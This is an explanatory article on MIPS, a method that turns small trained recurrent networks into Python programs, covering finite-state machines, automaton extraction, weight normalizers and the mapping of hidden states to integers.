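# Converting small trained recurrent networks into Python code

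## Recurrent networks, finite-state machines and programs found from examples

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match a set of worked examples. The trained network can be perfectly accurate on a task even if a person can't interpret those numbers. Some small networks can be converted into ordinary code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), which trains a small recurrent network on examples of a task and then, without human help, writes a Python program intended to do what the network does.

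Binary addition is a good first case. The network receives two strings of ten bits, one bit from each string at every step, starting with the lowest-order digit, and has to output the digits of the sum. Here is the program that MIPS wrote from the trained network, with the variables renamed and some bookkeeping lines folded together:

```
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
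        c, d = s[i], t[i]
        digit = carry ^ c ^ d
        carry = carry + c + d > 1
        result.append(digit)
    return result
```

The symbol `^` means exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. The next line sets the carry to 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. This is column addition as taught in school, and engineers call the arrangement a ripple-carry adder. The training examples held only pairs of strings and their sums (without any carry out of the tenth column), so the network learned to carry during training. Michaud and colleagues also obtained a machine-checked proof that the program adds any two ten-bit strings correctly.

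### What a recurrent network computes

Two functions define the network:

```
h_i = f(h_(i-1), x_i)
y_i = g(h_i)
```

Here x_i is the input at step i, h_i is the hidden state after that step, and y_i is the output. The update function f computes the new hidden state from the old one and the new input. The output function g computes the output from the hidden state alone, so h must store any information from earlier inputs that affects the output. The same f and g apply at every step. In MIPS the hidden state starts at zero.

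A recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number is small enough to set by hand. Suppose its update function is f(h, x) = w·h + v·x + b and its output function is g(h) = u·h + c. The multipliers w, v and u are weights, and the added constants b and c are biases. Functions like these, which multiply each input by a fixed number and add the results and a constant, are called affine. If the weights are all 1, the biases are 0 and the hidden state starts at 0, the network keeps a running sum. On the inputs 3, −1, 4, its hidden state and output are both 3, 2, 6.

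Training seldom produces such tidy values. The program that MIPS extracted from a network trained on this same running-sum task starts its one variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable. After the inputs 3, −1 and 4, the variable is 878 and the output is 6, the correct sum. Many different weight settings give identical outputs, so MIPS tries to simplify a network before extracting a program from it.

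Composing affine functions only gives another affine function, and no affine function computes an absolute value, a maximum or the XOR of two bits. Networks therefore apply a simple nonlinear function between their affine layers. MIPS uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two ReLUs make an absolute value, since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. For two bits h and x, |h − x| is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ, which is their XOR. So take a network whose hidden state is a single number, with f(h, x) = ReLU(h − x) + ReLU(x − h) and g(h) = h. Starting from h = 0, it outputs the parity of the bits so far, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even.

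### Finite-state machines and lookup tables

The hidden state of the parity network is only ever 0 or 1. Four rows describe everything it can do:

| Hidden state | Input bit | Next hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even so far) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (even so far) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (odd so far) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (odd so far) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A list of the next state and output for every pair of state and input is a lookup table. It describes a finite-state machine, which has finitely many states, one of them the starting state, and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and input. Much of the older literature deals with machines that read a whole string and then accept or reject it. These machines also have some states marked as accepting, and are usually called deterministic finite automata. The networks in MIPS give an output at every step instead, but the idea of a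 state is the same.

The parity network has two states because its designer chose the weights to produce two. A trained network's weights are not chosen by hand, but on these tasks it can still reach only finitely many hidden states, even though its hidden state is a list of decimals that could in principle take infinitely many values. Suppose each input is one of k symbols and no sequence is longer than L. The starting state is fixed and f is deterministic, so each prefix of a sequence leads to exactly one hidden state. There are 1 + k + k² + … + k^L prefixes, counting the empty one, so the network can reach at most that many hidden states. With ten steps, the bound is 2,047 for single bits and 1,398,101 for the adder, which receives one of four possible pairs of bits at each step.

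Any recurrent network, even an untrained one, is a finite-state machine on discrete sequences of bounded length, but a table with a million states doesn't help a reader understand the network. Extraction is worthwhile because training often leaves the hidden states in clusters. Michaud and colleagues plotted about ten thousand hidden states of the adder network and found four tight clusters, which they identified with the four combinations of output digit and carry bit. If all the states in a cluster produce the same outputs for any later inputs, a single state can replace the whole cluster, and the adder's table shrinks to 16 rows.

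The counting argument fails if input length is unlimited. Given an endless string of ones, the running-sum network passes through 1, 2, 3 and so on without repeating a state.

### Programs from examples

MIPS takes its goal from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, which Michaud and colleagues trace back to Alonzo Church in 1957. They work on program synthesis from examples, also called programming by example, in which the only description of the task is a set of inputs with their correct outputs. Such examples never determine a unique program. If the input 1, 0, 1 should give 1, 1, 0, the program could compute the parity of all bits so far or the parity of the last three bits, and the two first differ at the fourth bit. Many methods in this field search through a space of possible programs, usually with some preference for short ones. In MIPS, most of the search happens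 during training, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors, but MIPS still searches for formulas at the end.

That last search is symbolic regression. Ordinary regression fits the coefficients of an equation whose form is chosen in advance, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches over the forms. Given the pairs (−2, 2), (0, 0) and (3, 3), it might try x, then −x, then |x|, and stop at the first expression that reproduces all the data. Scientists use it to find compact equations for measurements. MIPS applies it to the lookup tables for f and g, which is much easier than applying it to the task itself. In binary addition, for example, the adder's next carry depends on only three bits, while the tenth digit of the sum depends on twenty input bits.

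Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what procedure a trained network carries out, based on its weights and internal values. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Neel Nanda's talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* compares the work to recovering source code from a compiled program. Most such work has needed a person to examine one network at a time, and Michaud and colleagues judge that it had produced pseudocode at best. MIPS is an attempt to automate the work for a narrow class of networks and produce code that runs.

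### Earlier work on extracting automata

Researchers were turning recurrent networks into finite-state machines more than thirty years before MIPS. Marvin Minsky had already given the link between neural networks and automata a chapter in a 1967 textbook. *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, which Giles, Miller and colleagues presented at the 1991 NIPS machine-learning conference, described a procedure that later work largely followed. They divided the range of each hidden number into q equal intervals, which cut the space of hidden states into q^N boxes for N numbers. Each box the network reached became a state, and the network's moves between boxes became the transitions. A standard algorithm then merged the redundant states. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated another extraction method at the same conference.

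Giles and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated ten-state machine that they had not looked at beforehand. Networks with six and ten hidden numbers learned from 1,000 example strings, and the extraction recovered the machine exactly. The networks themselves still misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 bits, usually under 1%, while the extracted machine made no errors. *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) notes the same pattern. This is probably because small numerical errors build up in a network over a long string, but not in a machine with discrete states.

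John Kolen questioned the whole approach in 1994. He argued that two nearly equal hidden states can move apart as the network runs, so a box drawn around both may seem to have two different successors for the same input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested this concern in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, using seven small standard languages of zeros and ones, and found that extraction hardly depended on the network's starting state. That is reassuring for machines with three to six states, but it does not settle the matter for larger ones.

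The number of boxes was the more practical obstacle, since q = 2 and 50 hidden numbers already give 2^50 of them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran the box method on networks with 50 or more hidden numbers. It failed to finish within 1,000 seconds and left partial machines that often had more than 60,000 states. Their own method starts with a tiny guess at the machine and enlarges it only when it finds a string on which the guess and the network disagree. On networks with up to 500 hidden numbers, trained to imitate ten-state machines, it nearly always returned a machine with 10 or 11 states within 30 seconds, and the results agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of the strings tested.

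The method used by Weiss and colleagues also found faults that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple e-mail addresses with no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method quickly found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Weiss and colleagues could not extract a usable machine from that network, and suspected that it had learned something too complicated for a small machine to represent.

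### What MIPS adds

Those methods produce a list of numbered states and the transitions between them. This is a good explanation of a machine with five states, but a poor one as memory grows, because the number of states doubles with every bit the network has to remember. A network that stores the last ten bits it has read has 1,024 states, and with two possible inputs its lookup table has 2,048 rows. For the same update, a programmer would write one line that drops the oldest bit and appends the new one.

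MIPS looks for that second kind of description. It splits the hidden state into separate variables, each a bit or a whole number, and replaces the table with a formula for each variable. For the ten-bit memory this would mean ten short assignments, which is longer than the programmer's line but far shorter than the table. The advantage is greater for whole numbers, because a table for a running sum has no row for a total that never came up in training, while the formula "old total plus new input" covers every total. The network itself may not follow the formula for those unseen totals. Unlike automaton extraction, MIPS assumes that the clusters of hidden states are arranged in a way that corresponds to bits or whole numbers.

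Ten authors wrote the MIPS paper, nine of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one, Chloe Loughridge, at Harvard. Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao, Vedang Lad and Ziming Liu contributed equally, and the physicist Max Tegmark was among the supervisors. The preprint came out in February 2024. Lad presented the method again that May in his MIT thesis, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (2024), and the journal *Entropy* published a revised version of the paper, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), in December. MIPS solved 32 of the 62 small tasks it was tested on. According to the journal version, the work was meant as a proof of concept that a learned algorithm can be converted into code fully automatically, not as an attempt to beat other ways of synthesising programs.

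MIPS works in four steps:

1. Train recurrent networks on the task and look for the smallest one that performs it without error on test data.
2. Simplify that network's weights while trying to keep its accuracy.
3. Group the hidden states and translate them into bits or whole numbers, so that lookup tables can replace f and g.
4. Search for a short formula that reproduces each table, and insert the formulas into a Python loop.

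## Training the smallest network and putting its weights in a standard form

The first step in MIPS settles how large the network should be. Michaud and colleagues looked for the simplest network that could learn each task, because its algorithm should be the easiest to recover. Five whole numbers fix the size of a network:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | how many numbers the hidden state holds | 1 to 128 |
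| w_f | width of f: ReLU units in each of its ReLU layers | 1 to 256 |
| d_f | depth of f: how many layers it has | 1 to 3 |
| w_g | width of g | 1 to 256 |
| d_g | depth of g | 1 to 3 |

A depth of 1 means a single affine layer, so the width has no effect. A depth of 2 puts one layer of ReLU units before the affine layer, and a depth of 3 puts two. The ranges give 75,497,472 combinations, far too many to train one by one.

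### Searching the combinations

MIPS puts the combinations in order and looks for the earliest one that works. It compares them by the depth of g, then the depth of f, then n, then the width of g, and finally the width of f, using each number only to break ties in the earlier ones. Any network with an affine g therefore comes before any network with a ReLU layer in g, even if the first network is larger in every other way.

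For every combination that it tries, MIPS trains five networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Training takes 10,000 or 20,000 steps, depending on the task, with 4,096 examples per step. The Adam optimizer, a common algorithm for adjusting weights, runs at a learning rate of 0.001 and tries to reduce this measure of error, the loss:

```
loss = ½ log(1 + (x − y)²)
```

Here x is the network's output and y is the correct value. For small errors the loss is almost the same as half the squared error, but it grows much more slowly for large ones. An error of 100 gives a loss of about 4.6, compared with 5,000 for half the squared error. Michaud and colleagues found that training was more stable with this loss than with the usual mean squared error.

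The search stops only when a network reaches perfect accuracy. MIPS tests the networks on batches of 65,536 examples, and a combination passes if at least one of its five networks gets a whole batch right. This test is more thorough for tasks with fewer possible inputs. A batch can easily include all 1,024 strings of ten bits, but it holds at most one in sixteen of the 1,048,576 possible pairs of strings in binary addition.

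MIPS first sweeps upward through the order. If all five networks fail, it multiplies the position by 2^(1/4), about 1.19, and tries the combination there. (Michaud and colleagues write that they increase the position "by" this number, but adding 1.19 to a position in the tens of thousands would barely change it.) From the stated starting position of 65,536, the sweep can try at most 41 combinations before the list ends. After a success, MIPS runs a binary search below the successful position to find the earliest combination that works.

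The search may miss the smallest network that works. A binary search is only reliable if every combination after a working one also works, and this order doesn't have that property. For example, a network with one hidden number and a single ReLU unit comes directly after the largest affine networks, which have 128 hidden numbers. A combination that could work can also fail all five of its training attempts by chance.

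The published starting point doesn't fit the published order. Michaud and colleagues give the starting combination as (1, 1, 2, 1, 1) and list the five sizes as n, w_f, d_f, w_g, d_g. In that order, the 2 is the depth of f, and the combination is at position 8,388,608. The combination at position 65,536, counting from 0, has two hidden numbers and a 1 everywhere else. The starting combination would be this one if its five numbers are in order of importance, so that the 2 is n, which is the most likely explanation. This would be a sensible place to start, because the 65,536 positions before it all describe the same network, with one hidden number and affine f and g, and the binary search can still go back to that network. Neither the preprint nor the journal version resolves this, and only the project's code could show which starting point the search used.

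### What the search found

Of the 62 networks that the search selected, 24 have an affine f, 36 have one ReLU layer in f, and two have two. Most of the hidden states are tiny. In the journal's table, 17 networks have a single hidden number, although the count in the text is 16. The largest hidden state holds 81 numbers, for a task that converts a row of pixels with 16 shades to black and white. Some of the sizes are easy to explain. For example, when the task was to output the number from k steps earlier, the network had k + 1 hidden numbers, enough to store the current input and the k before it.

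The preprint's version of this table seems to have the columns for f and g swapped, judging by two of the extracted programs. The program for Abs_Diff, the task of finding the absolute difference between the current number and the previous one, stores both numbers and takes the absolute value only when it computes the output, so the ReLU layer should be in g. The program for Abs_Current, the task of finding the absolute value of the current number, takes the absolute value during the update and outputs the stored result, so the ReLU layer should be in f. In the preprint, Michaud and colleagues have the ReLU layer in f for Abs_Diff and in g for Abs_Current. The journal's table reverses this and matches the programs. It also fits the search order, which tries a deep g last, since Abs_Diff is the only task in the table whose g has a ReLU layer. The journal version doesn't mention the correction,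 so the swap is an inference from this evidence.

A network can pass the accuracy test without giving exact outputs. The task Bitwise_Or asks for 1 if at least one of two input bits, c and d, is 1. The search chose an affine network with one hidden number, although OR is not an affine function. The closest affine fit is 0.25 + 0.5(c + d):

| c + d | Affine output | Correct answer | Error | Rounded output |
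|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Every output of the OR network is off by 0.25, which gives a loss of ½ log(1.0625) = 0.0303, the loss that Michaud and colleagues report. Rounding to the nearest whole number makes every answer right, so their accuracy figure evidently counts rounded outputs. The network for bitwise AND has the same loss for the same reason. MIPS then turned the approximate OR network into an exact rule, `c+d>0`. Some networks for sums also have little room for error. The one that adds the last seven numbers also has a loss of 0.0303, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, and rounding gives the wrong answer once an error passes 0.5.

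The network with the smallest hidden state doesn't always implement the simplest algorithm. To output the parity of the last two bits (the task Parity_Last2), a program has to remember the last bit and compare it with the new one. The program that MIPS extracted uses two variables, one for the last bit and one for the answer. A recurrent network could do the same with two hidden numbers and three ReLU units, two to compute |a − c| and one to copy the new bit. The search instead selected a network with one hidden number and 229 ReLU units in f, because it prioritizes a smaller n over a narrower f. Including biases, that network has 919 parameters, while the one with two hidden numbers would have 23.

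The single hidden number has to encode both the answer and the last bit. It could be the answer plus a small offset whose sign records whether the last bit was 0 or 1. For example, −0.185 and 0.185 both round to 0, while 0.815 and 1.185 both round to 1. The reported loss of 0.0168 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.185, which is only circumstantial evidence for this encoding. Whatever the encoding is, f has to separate the answer from the last bit at every step, which is probably why it is so wide.

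### Different weights, same behaviour

Even a network of the right size usually comes out of training with weights that look random. Take the task of adding the last two inputs. Each of these two networks does it with two hidden numbers, which both update at the same moment:

```
plain:   p ← q         q ← x             y = p + q
mixed:   p ← s − p     s ← s − p + x     y = s
```

The plain network keeps the previous input in p and the current one in q. The mixed network keeps the previous input in p and the sum of both inputs in s, so it recovers the current input as s − p when it needs to move it. Both networks give the same outputs on every sequence (for example, 3 and then 7 on the inputs 3 and 4), but a reader would recognise the algorithm much sooner in the plain version.

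The general rule needs matrices, which are grids of weights. When f is affine, the network has the form

```
f(h, x) = W h + V x + b
g(h)    = G(U h + c)
```

where W, V and U are matrices, b and c are lists of biases, and G is whatever g does after its first affine operation. Choose any matrix A that has an inverse A⁻¹, and let the network carry Ah where it used to carry h. The outputs stay exactly the same if the weights change as follows:

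```
W → A W A⁻¹     V → A V     b → A b     U → U A⁻¹
```

Each A⁻¹ cancels an A, and a hidden state that starts at zero still starts at zero. The matrix A = [1 0; 1 1], with semicolons separating rows, turns the plain network into the mixed one and changes W from [0 1; 0 0] to [−1 1; −1 1]. A random A would fill W with arbitrary decimals.

A symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its outputs the same. Michaud and colleagues attribute the messy weights to the random starting point of training, which in effect applies a random symmetry to the network. MIPS looks for the symmetry, given by A, that makes the weights simplest. Liao (2024), in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, an MIT thesis that includes the MIPS work, describes this as putting the network into a normal form, like reducing a fraction to lowest terms.

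The symmetry still exists if f has ReLU layers. MIPS then multiplies by A after the last layer of f, and by A⁻¹ before the first layers of f and g. But W no longer describes the whole update, because MIPS computes it as if the ReLUs were absent, so W may have a simple form even when f does not. This limits what the normalizers can do for 38 of the 62 networks.

### The five normalizers

MIPS applies five normalizers, always in the same order: whitening, Jordan normal form, Toeplitz, de-bias and quantization.

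Whitening evens out the scale of the hidden numbers. MIPS runs the training data through the network, collects all the hidden states and computes their uncentered covariance matrix C, which holds the average of every product of two hidden numbers. It then sets A = C^(−1/2), which turns the covariance matrix into the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere). Suppose the first of two hidden numbers is always five times the last value of the second, so that W = [0 5; 0 0]. If their mean squares are 100 and 4 and they are uncorrelated, then C = [100 0; 0 4], A = [0.1 0; 0 0.5] and the new W is [0 1; 0 0]. MIPS does not rescale any direction with a covariance below 0.1, because scaling up a nearly constant direction would mostly amplify noise. Whitening only serves to make the next calculation numerically safer, and that calculation undoes it.

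The Jordan normal form makes W as simple as possible. An eigenvector of W is a direction that W only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If W has enough eigenvectors to serve as axes for the hidden state, it becomes diagonal, and each hidden number evolves independently of the others. For example, the matrix [0 1; 1 0] swaps two numbers. If the hidden state holds their sum and difference instead, the matrix becomes [1 0; 0 −1], because a swap preserves the sum and flips the sign of the difference.

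The plain network above stores a number using the matrix [0 1; 0 0], which moves the second number into the first place and clears the second. This matrix can't be made diagonal. Its only eigenvalue is 0, so the diagonal version would be all zeros and would erase both numbers in one step. The Jordan normal form, which every matrix has, allows 1s just above the diagonal between equal eigenvalues. The mixed network's matrix, [−1 1; −1 1], has the Jordan form [0 1; 0 0], so putting it in Jordan form produces the plain network's W. The matrix [1 1; 0 1], also in Jordan form, adds the velocity to the position at every step, which suits the benchmark task about a body under gravity.

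When W has complex eigenvalues, MIPS converts each conjugate pair into a real block that rotates and scales two hidden numbers. This doesn't always make W simpler. In the benchmark's spring task, where a mass moves under an input force and the pull of a spring, W can be the whole-number matrix [0 1; −1 1]. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 0.866i, so its standard form is a 60-degree rotation matrix with entries 0.5 and ±0.866.

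Michaud and colleagues make this step conditional on an affine g in the main text but refer to a linear f in the appendix. The algebra supports the appendix, because f, not g, contains W.

### Why the Jordan form needs a threshold

The Jordan form is very sensitive to small errors, which every trained network has. Consider a memory of five places with an error e in one corner of W:

```
0 1 0 0 0
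0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0 1
e 0 0 0 0
```

If e is 0, all five eigenvalues are 0 and the matrix is already in Jordan form. Otherwise each eigenvalue λ satisfies λ⁵ = e. An error of 0.00001 gives five eigenvalues of size 0.1, spaced evenly around a circle in the complex plane, so the eigenvalues move 10,000 times as far as the weight did. Because they are all different, the exact Jordan form is now diagonal and looks nothing like a memory. The behaviour has hardly changed, since the error only brings each input back five steps later at one hundred-thousandth of its strength.

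Michaud and colleagues show the same problem with the matrix [0 1; δ 0], whose eigenvalues are √δ and −√δ. The transformation to the diagonal form contains √δ, and its inverse contains 1/(2√δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 0. More precise arithmetic would not help, so MIPS needs a rule for when two eigenvalues count as equal. It treats eigenvalues within 0.7 of each other as equal and replaces them with their average. In the five-place memory, the eigenvalues are less than 0.2 apart and average 0, so MIPS again identifies the network as a memory. It also checks that the groups are consistent. The eigenvalues 0, 0.5 and 1 would fail, because 0.5 is within 0.7 of both 0 and 1, but 0 and 1 are more than 0.7 apart.

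A threshold of 0.7 for merging eigenvalues is very coarse, but it works for algorithms whose eigenvalues are 0, 1 and −1, as is typical of copying, counting and adding. A network that combined a running total with an average that halves at each step would have eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, which MIPS would wrongly merge. Any invertible A preserves the outputs, so this mistake should make the weights less simple but not make the network less accurate, provided that MIPS applies A and its inverse exactly.

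### Inputs, biases and rounding

The Toeplitz normalizer simplifies V, the matrix that brings in the input. A Toeplitz matrix has the same value all along each diagonal. If it is also zero below the main diagonal, as in [p q; 0 p], then it commutes with a Jordan block of the same size. Using it as A therefore leaves W unchanged, and MIPS is free to choose p and q to tidy V. Suppose the Jordan step has produced this network for the sum of the last two inputs:

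```
h1 ← h2 + 3x     h2 ← 2x     y = 0.5 h1 − 0.25 h2
```

Here V is the column (3, 2). The matrix A = [0.5 −0.75; 0 0.5] turns it into (0, 1), and the network becomes the plain one:

```
h1 ← h2          h2 ← x      y = h1 + h2
```

Finding A requires dividing by the bottom number of the column, here 2, and dividing by a number near zero would produce huge weights. MIPS therefore uses the column whose bottom number has the largest absolute value, and it skips the step if that value is 0.0001 or less.

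De-bias removes constants that the network adds to its hidden state but that don't affect the next hidden state. Suppose the first line above were h1 ← h2 + 5, with the output y = h1 + h2 − 5. The next update doesn't use the old h1, so the 5 affects only g. MIPS can drop the 5 from b and add 5 to the bias in g, which brings that bias to 0. In general, it looks for directions that W sends to zero, or in practice shrinks to less than a tenth of their length. A constant in h2 would have to stay, since the next update carries it into h1.

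Quantization rounds every weight and bias that lies within 0.01 of a whole number. The matrix [0.004 0.998; −0.003 0.001] becomes [0 1; 0 0], while a weight of 0.98 stays as it is. Unlike a symmetry transformation, rounding changes what the network computes, which can be an improvement. A running sum that multiplies its total by 0.995 at each step has lost about 9% of the first input by the end of a 20-step sequence, and rounding the weight to 1 stops the loss. If 0.995 were the correct value, rounding it would make the network less accurate. On some simple tasks, every weight ends up as a whole number.

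### The sum of the last five numbers

Michaud and colleagues illustrate the effect of the normalizers with the task of adding the last five inputs (Sum_Last5). Without them, MIPS produced a program with these lines in its loop, where all five variables again update at the same moment:

```
a ← −b + c + 190
b ← b − c − d − e + x + 480
c ← b − e + 8
d ← −b + e − x + 472
e ← a + b − e − 187
y = −d + 483
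```

With the normalizers, it produced these:

```
a ← x     b ← a     c ← b     d ← c     e ← d
y = a + b + c + d + e
```

Both programs give the right answers. Here are their variables on the inputs 3 and 4:

| Program | Moment | a | b | c | d | e | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalizers | start | 198 | −11 | −3 | 483 | 0 | |
| | after 3 | 198 | −8 | −3 | 480 | 0 | 3 |
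| | after 4 | 195 | −1 | 0 | 476 | 3 | 7 |
| With normalizers | start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| | after 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| | after 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The normalized program is a memory with five places. Each input moves along one place per step and drops out after the fifth. Algebra shows that the first program is the same memory, except that its variables hold combinations of the inputs. Its d is always 483 minus the sum of the last five inputs, its e is the input from one step ago plus the input from four steps ago, and its a is 198 minus the inputs from one and two steps ago. The equivalence is hard to see from the listing. The normalizers cut the update lines from 15 variable terms and five constants to five variable terms and no constants, but they made the output line longer.

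The preprint's caption labels both listings, the one with normalizers and the one without, as the top one, so the caption alone doesn't show which program the normalizers produced. Liao already had the caption right in May 2024, and the journal version corrects it too. The appendix in both the preprint and the journal version still prints the tangled program, with the starting values 198, −10, −2, 482 and 1. These differ from the values in the table above, but the update sends the difference to zero, so both sets of starting values lead to identical numbers after one input.

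Michaud and colleagues also report that the normalizers sometimes decided whether MIPS solved a task at all, though they don't count the cases.

Michaud and colleagues mention one aid that works during training, a small L1 penalty. It adds to the loss an amount proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Networks that behave identically can have different L1 penalties. In the earlier example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 4 in the plain network and 6 in the mixed one, so the penalty favours the plain one. They found that the penalty sometimes lined up the grid of hidden states with the axes, which made it easier to translate the states into whole numbers.

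## Turning hidden states into bits and integers

The normalizers simplify a network's weights, but its hidden states are still lists of decimals. When the network returns to what should be the same state, the values may differ in the third decimal place, but a program needs one exact value for both visits. The benchmark's inputs and outputs are already bits or whole numbers, so MIPS only has to translate the hidden states. Michaud and colleagues plotted the hidden states of two networks for which this translation is possible.

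In the binary adder, the four clusters described earlier form a parallelogram, so changing the carry from 0 to 1 moves the hidden state by the same step whether the digit is 0 or 1. In the network for the sum of the last two inputs (Sum_Last2), the hidden states lie on a slanted two-dimensional grid (an integer lattice), where each point stands for a pair of whole numbers. The grid has gaps because some pairs never come up. For example, 10,000 random draws from the 10,000 pairs of numbers between 0 and 99 would miss about 37% of them.

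MIPS labels clusters with bits and grid points with whole numbers. Michaud and colleagues call combining the two straightforward but don't describe how to do it. A bit can also be treated as a whole number that takes only two values. The program for Previous_Equals_Current, which outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal, has one variable that is always 0 or 1 and another that holds the last input.

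### Labelling clusters with bits

A network that stores b bits has 2^b clusters, and MIPS has to assign a string of bits to each one. The clusters' positions don't reliably show the right assignment. Michaud and colleagues found that the clusters sometimes form a b-dimensional parallelogram and sometimes look random, possibly because a regular arrangement is less useful when the next operation on the bits is nonlinear. MIPS therefore tries every possible assignment and keeps the one that leads to the shortest Python program.

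Every assignment gives a program with the same behaviour, as long as each cluster has its own label. The choice only affects how the program reads. In the published adder, `a` is the output digit, `b` is the carry, and `c` and `d` are the two input bits:

```
a ← b ^ c ^ d                    b ← b+c+d>1      y = a
```

Suppose that `a` is instead 1 when the digit and the carry differ. The clusters are the same, but the rules become:

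```
a ← b+c+d==1 or b+c+d==2         b ← b+c+d>1      y = a ^ b
```

This version also adds correctly, but it is longer, so MIPS would reject it.

The number of assignments is the factorial of the number of clusters. Many of them differ only in the order of the bits or in which value of a bit counts as 1, so the last column leaves these duplicates out:

| Bits | Clusters | Assignments | Without duplicates |
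|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 840 |
| 4 | 16 | 20,922,789,888,000 | 54,486,432,000 |

This growth may explain one of the failures. MIPS solved the parity of the last three bits (Parity_Last3) with three variables, which means eight clusters and 40,320 assignments, but it failed on the parity of the last four (Parity_Last4). The Parity_Last4 network has to remember the last three bits for later steps and also output the parity of the last four. Together these can take 16 combinations, so the network needs at least 16 clusters. Trying every assignment would take about 242 days at a million per second. Noise seems a less likely cause, because the Parity_Last4 network had a lower training loss (0.0000003, against 0.00016 for Parity_Last3).

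This explanation is an inference, since Michaud and colleagues give no reason for the Parity_Last4 failure. Only the project's code could show whether the search over assignments was the obstacle. MIPS might instead have failed at the earlier step of separating the 16 clusters.

The number of bits doesn't have to match the size of the hidden state. The extracted program for Parity_Last2 uses two bits, though its network has only one hidden number, and the program for Parity_Last3 uses three bits, though its network has only two. Four separate points on a line work as well as the four corners of a parallelogram, because the labelling doesn't use their positions.

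MIPS also seems to leave some clusters separate that it could merge. The AND of two bits requires no memory, so one variable is enough, but the program for Bitwise_And has two, `a` and `b`, and outputs 1 only when both are 1. The other three combinations all output 0 and lead to the same outputs whatever inputs follow, so the older methods for extracting automata would have merged them. MIPS keeps them separate, and its rule for `a` has six bracketed conditions when it could be just `c and d`.

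### Finding the spacing of a grid

For whole numbers, the positions of the hidden states matter. MIPS assumes that every hidden state has the form

```
h = A k + b
```

where k is a tuple of whole numbers, the columns of the matrix A are the steps of the grid, and b is the position of the point k = 0. (This A is not the matrix that the normalizers use, and b no longer counts bits.) Michaud and colleagues call the method that finds A, b and the tuples an integer autoencoder, because it compresses each hidden state into whole numbers from which it can at least approximately recover the state. Most autoencoders are neural networks, but this one involves no training.

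The paper's one-dimensional example has hidden states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The distances between them are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, all multiples of 1.5. So A is 1.5, b can be 0.2, and the four states are Ak + b for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The formula also gives a point at 4.7 for k = 3, though that state was never observed.

The spacing is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of the distances, which is the largest number that divides all of them exactly. A spacing of 0.5 would also fit, but it would create many points that never occur. The usual way to find a GCD is Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder and repeats until nothing remains:

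```
6   = 1 × 4.5 + 1.5
4.5 = 3 × 1.5 + 0
```

The last remainder before zero, 1.5, is the GCD.

### Grids in two or more dimensions

When the hidden state has two numbers, MIPS has to find two steps, which usually point in slanted directions. It can treat any hidden state as the origin and work with the displacements of the others from it. Suppose these displacements are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). All three lie on the ordinary square grid, but no two of them generate it.

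Michaud and colleagues extend the GCD to this case by using areas. The parallelogram with sides (p, q) and (s, t) has area pt − qs, with a sign that depends on the order of the sides:

| Sides | Area |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 3) | 6 |
| (2, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 |
| (0, 3) and (1, 1) | −3 |

If the sides of a parallelogram are whole-number combinations of the displacements, its area is a whole-number combination of 6, 2 and −3. The smallest possible nonzero area is therefore their GCD, 1, which is the area of one grid cell.

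MIPS still needs two steps that enclose such a cell. The last two parallelograms in the table share the side (1, 1). With one side fixed, adding two displacements also adds their areas, so MIPS can run Euclid's algorithm on the areas and perform the same operations on the displacements:

```
areas:            −3   + 1 × 2      = −1
displacements:  (0, 3) + 1 × (2, 0) = (2, 3)
```

The area is 1, so (2, 3) and (1, 1) enclose a single cell and MIPS can stop. In three dimensions, the cells are slanted boxes and volumes replace areas. In general, the volume is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix whose rows are the sides.

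The steps (2, 3) and (1, 1) generate the right grid but are longer than necessary. MIPS shortens them by subtracting whole multiples of one step from another, which leaves the cell's area unchanged. Here (2, 3) − 2 × (1, 1) = (0, 1), and then (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), giving the steps of the standard square grid.

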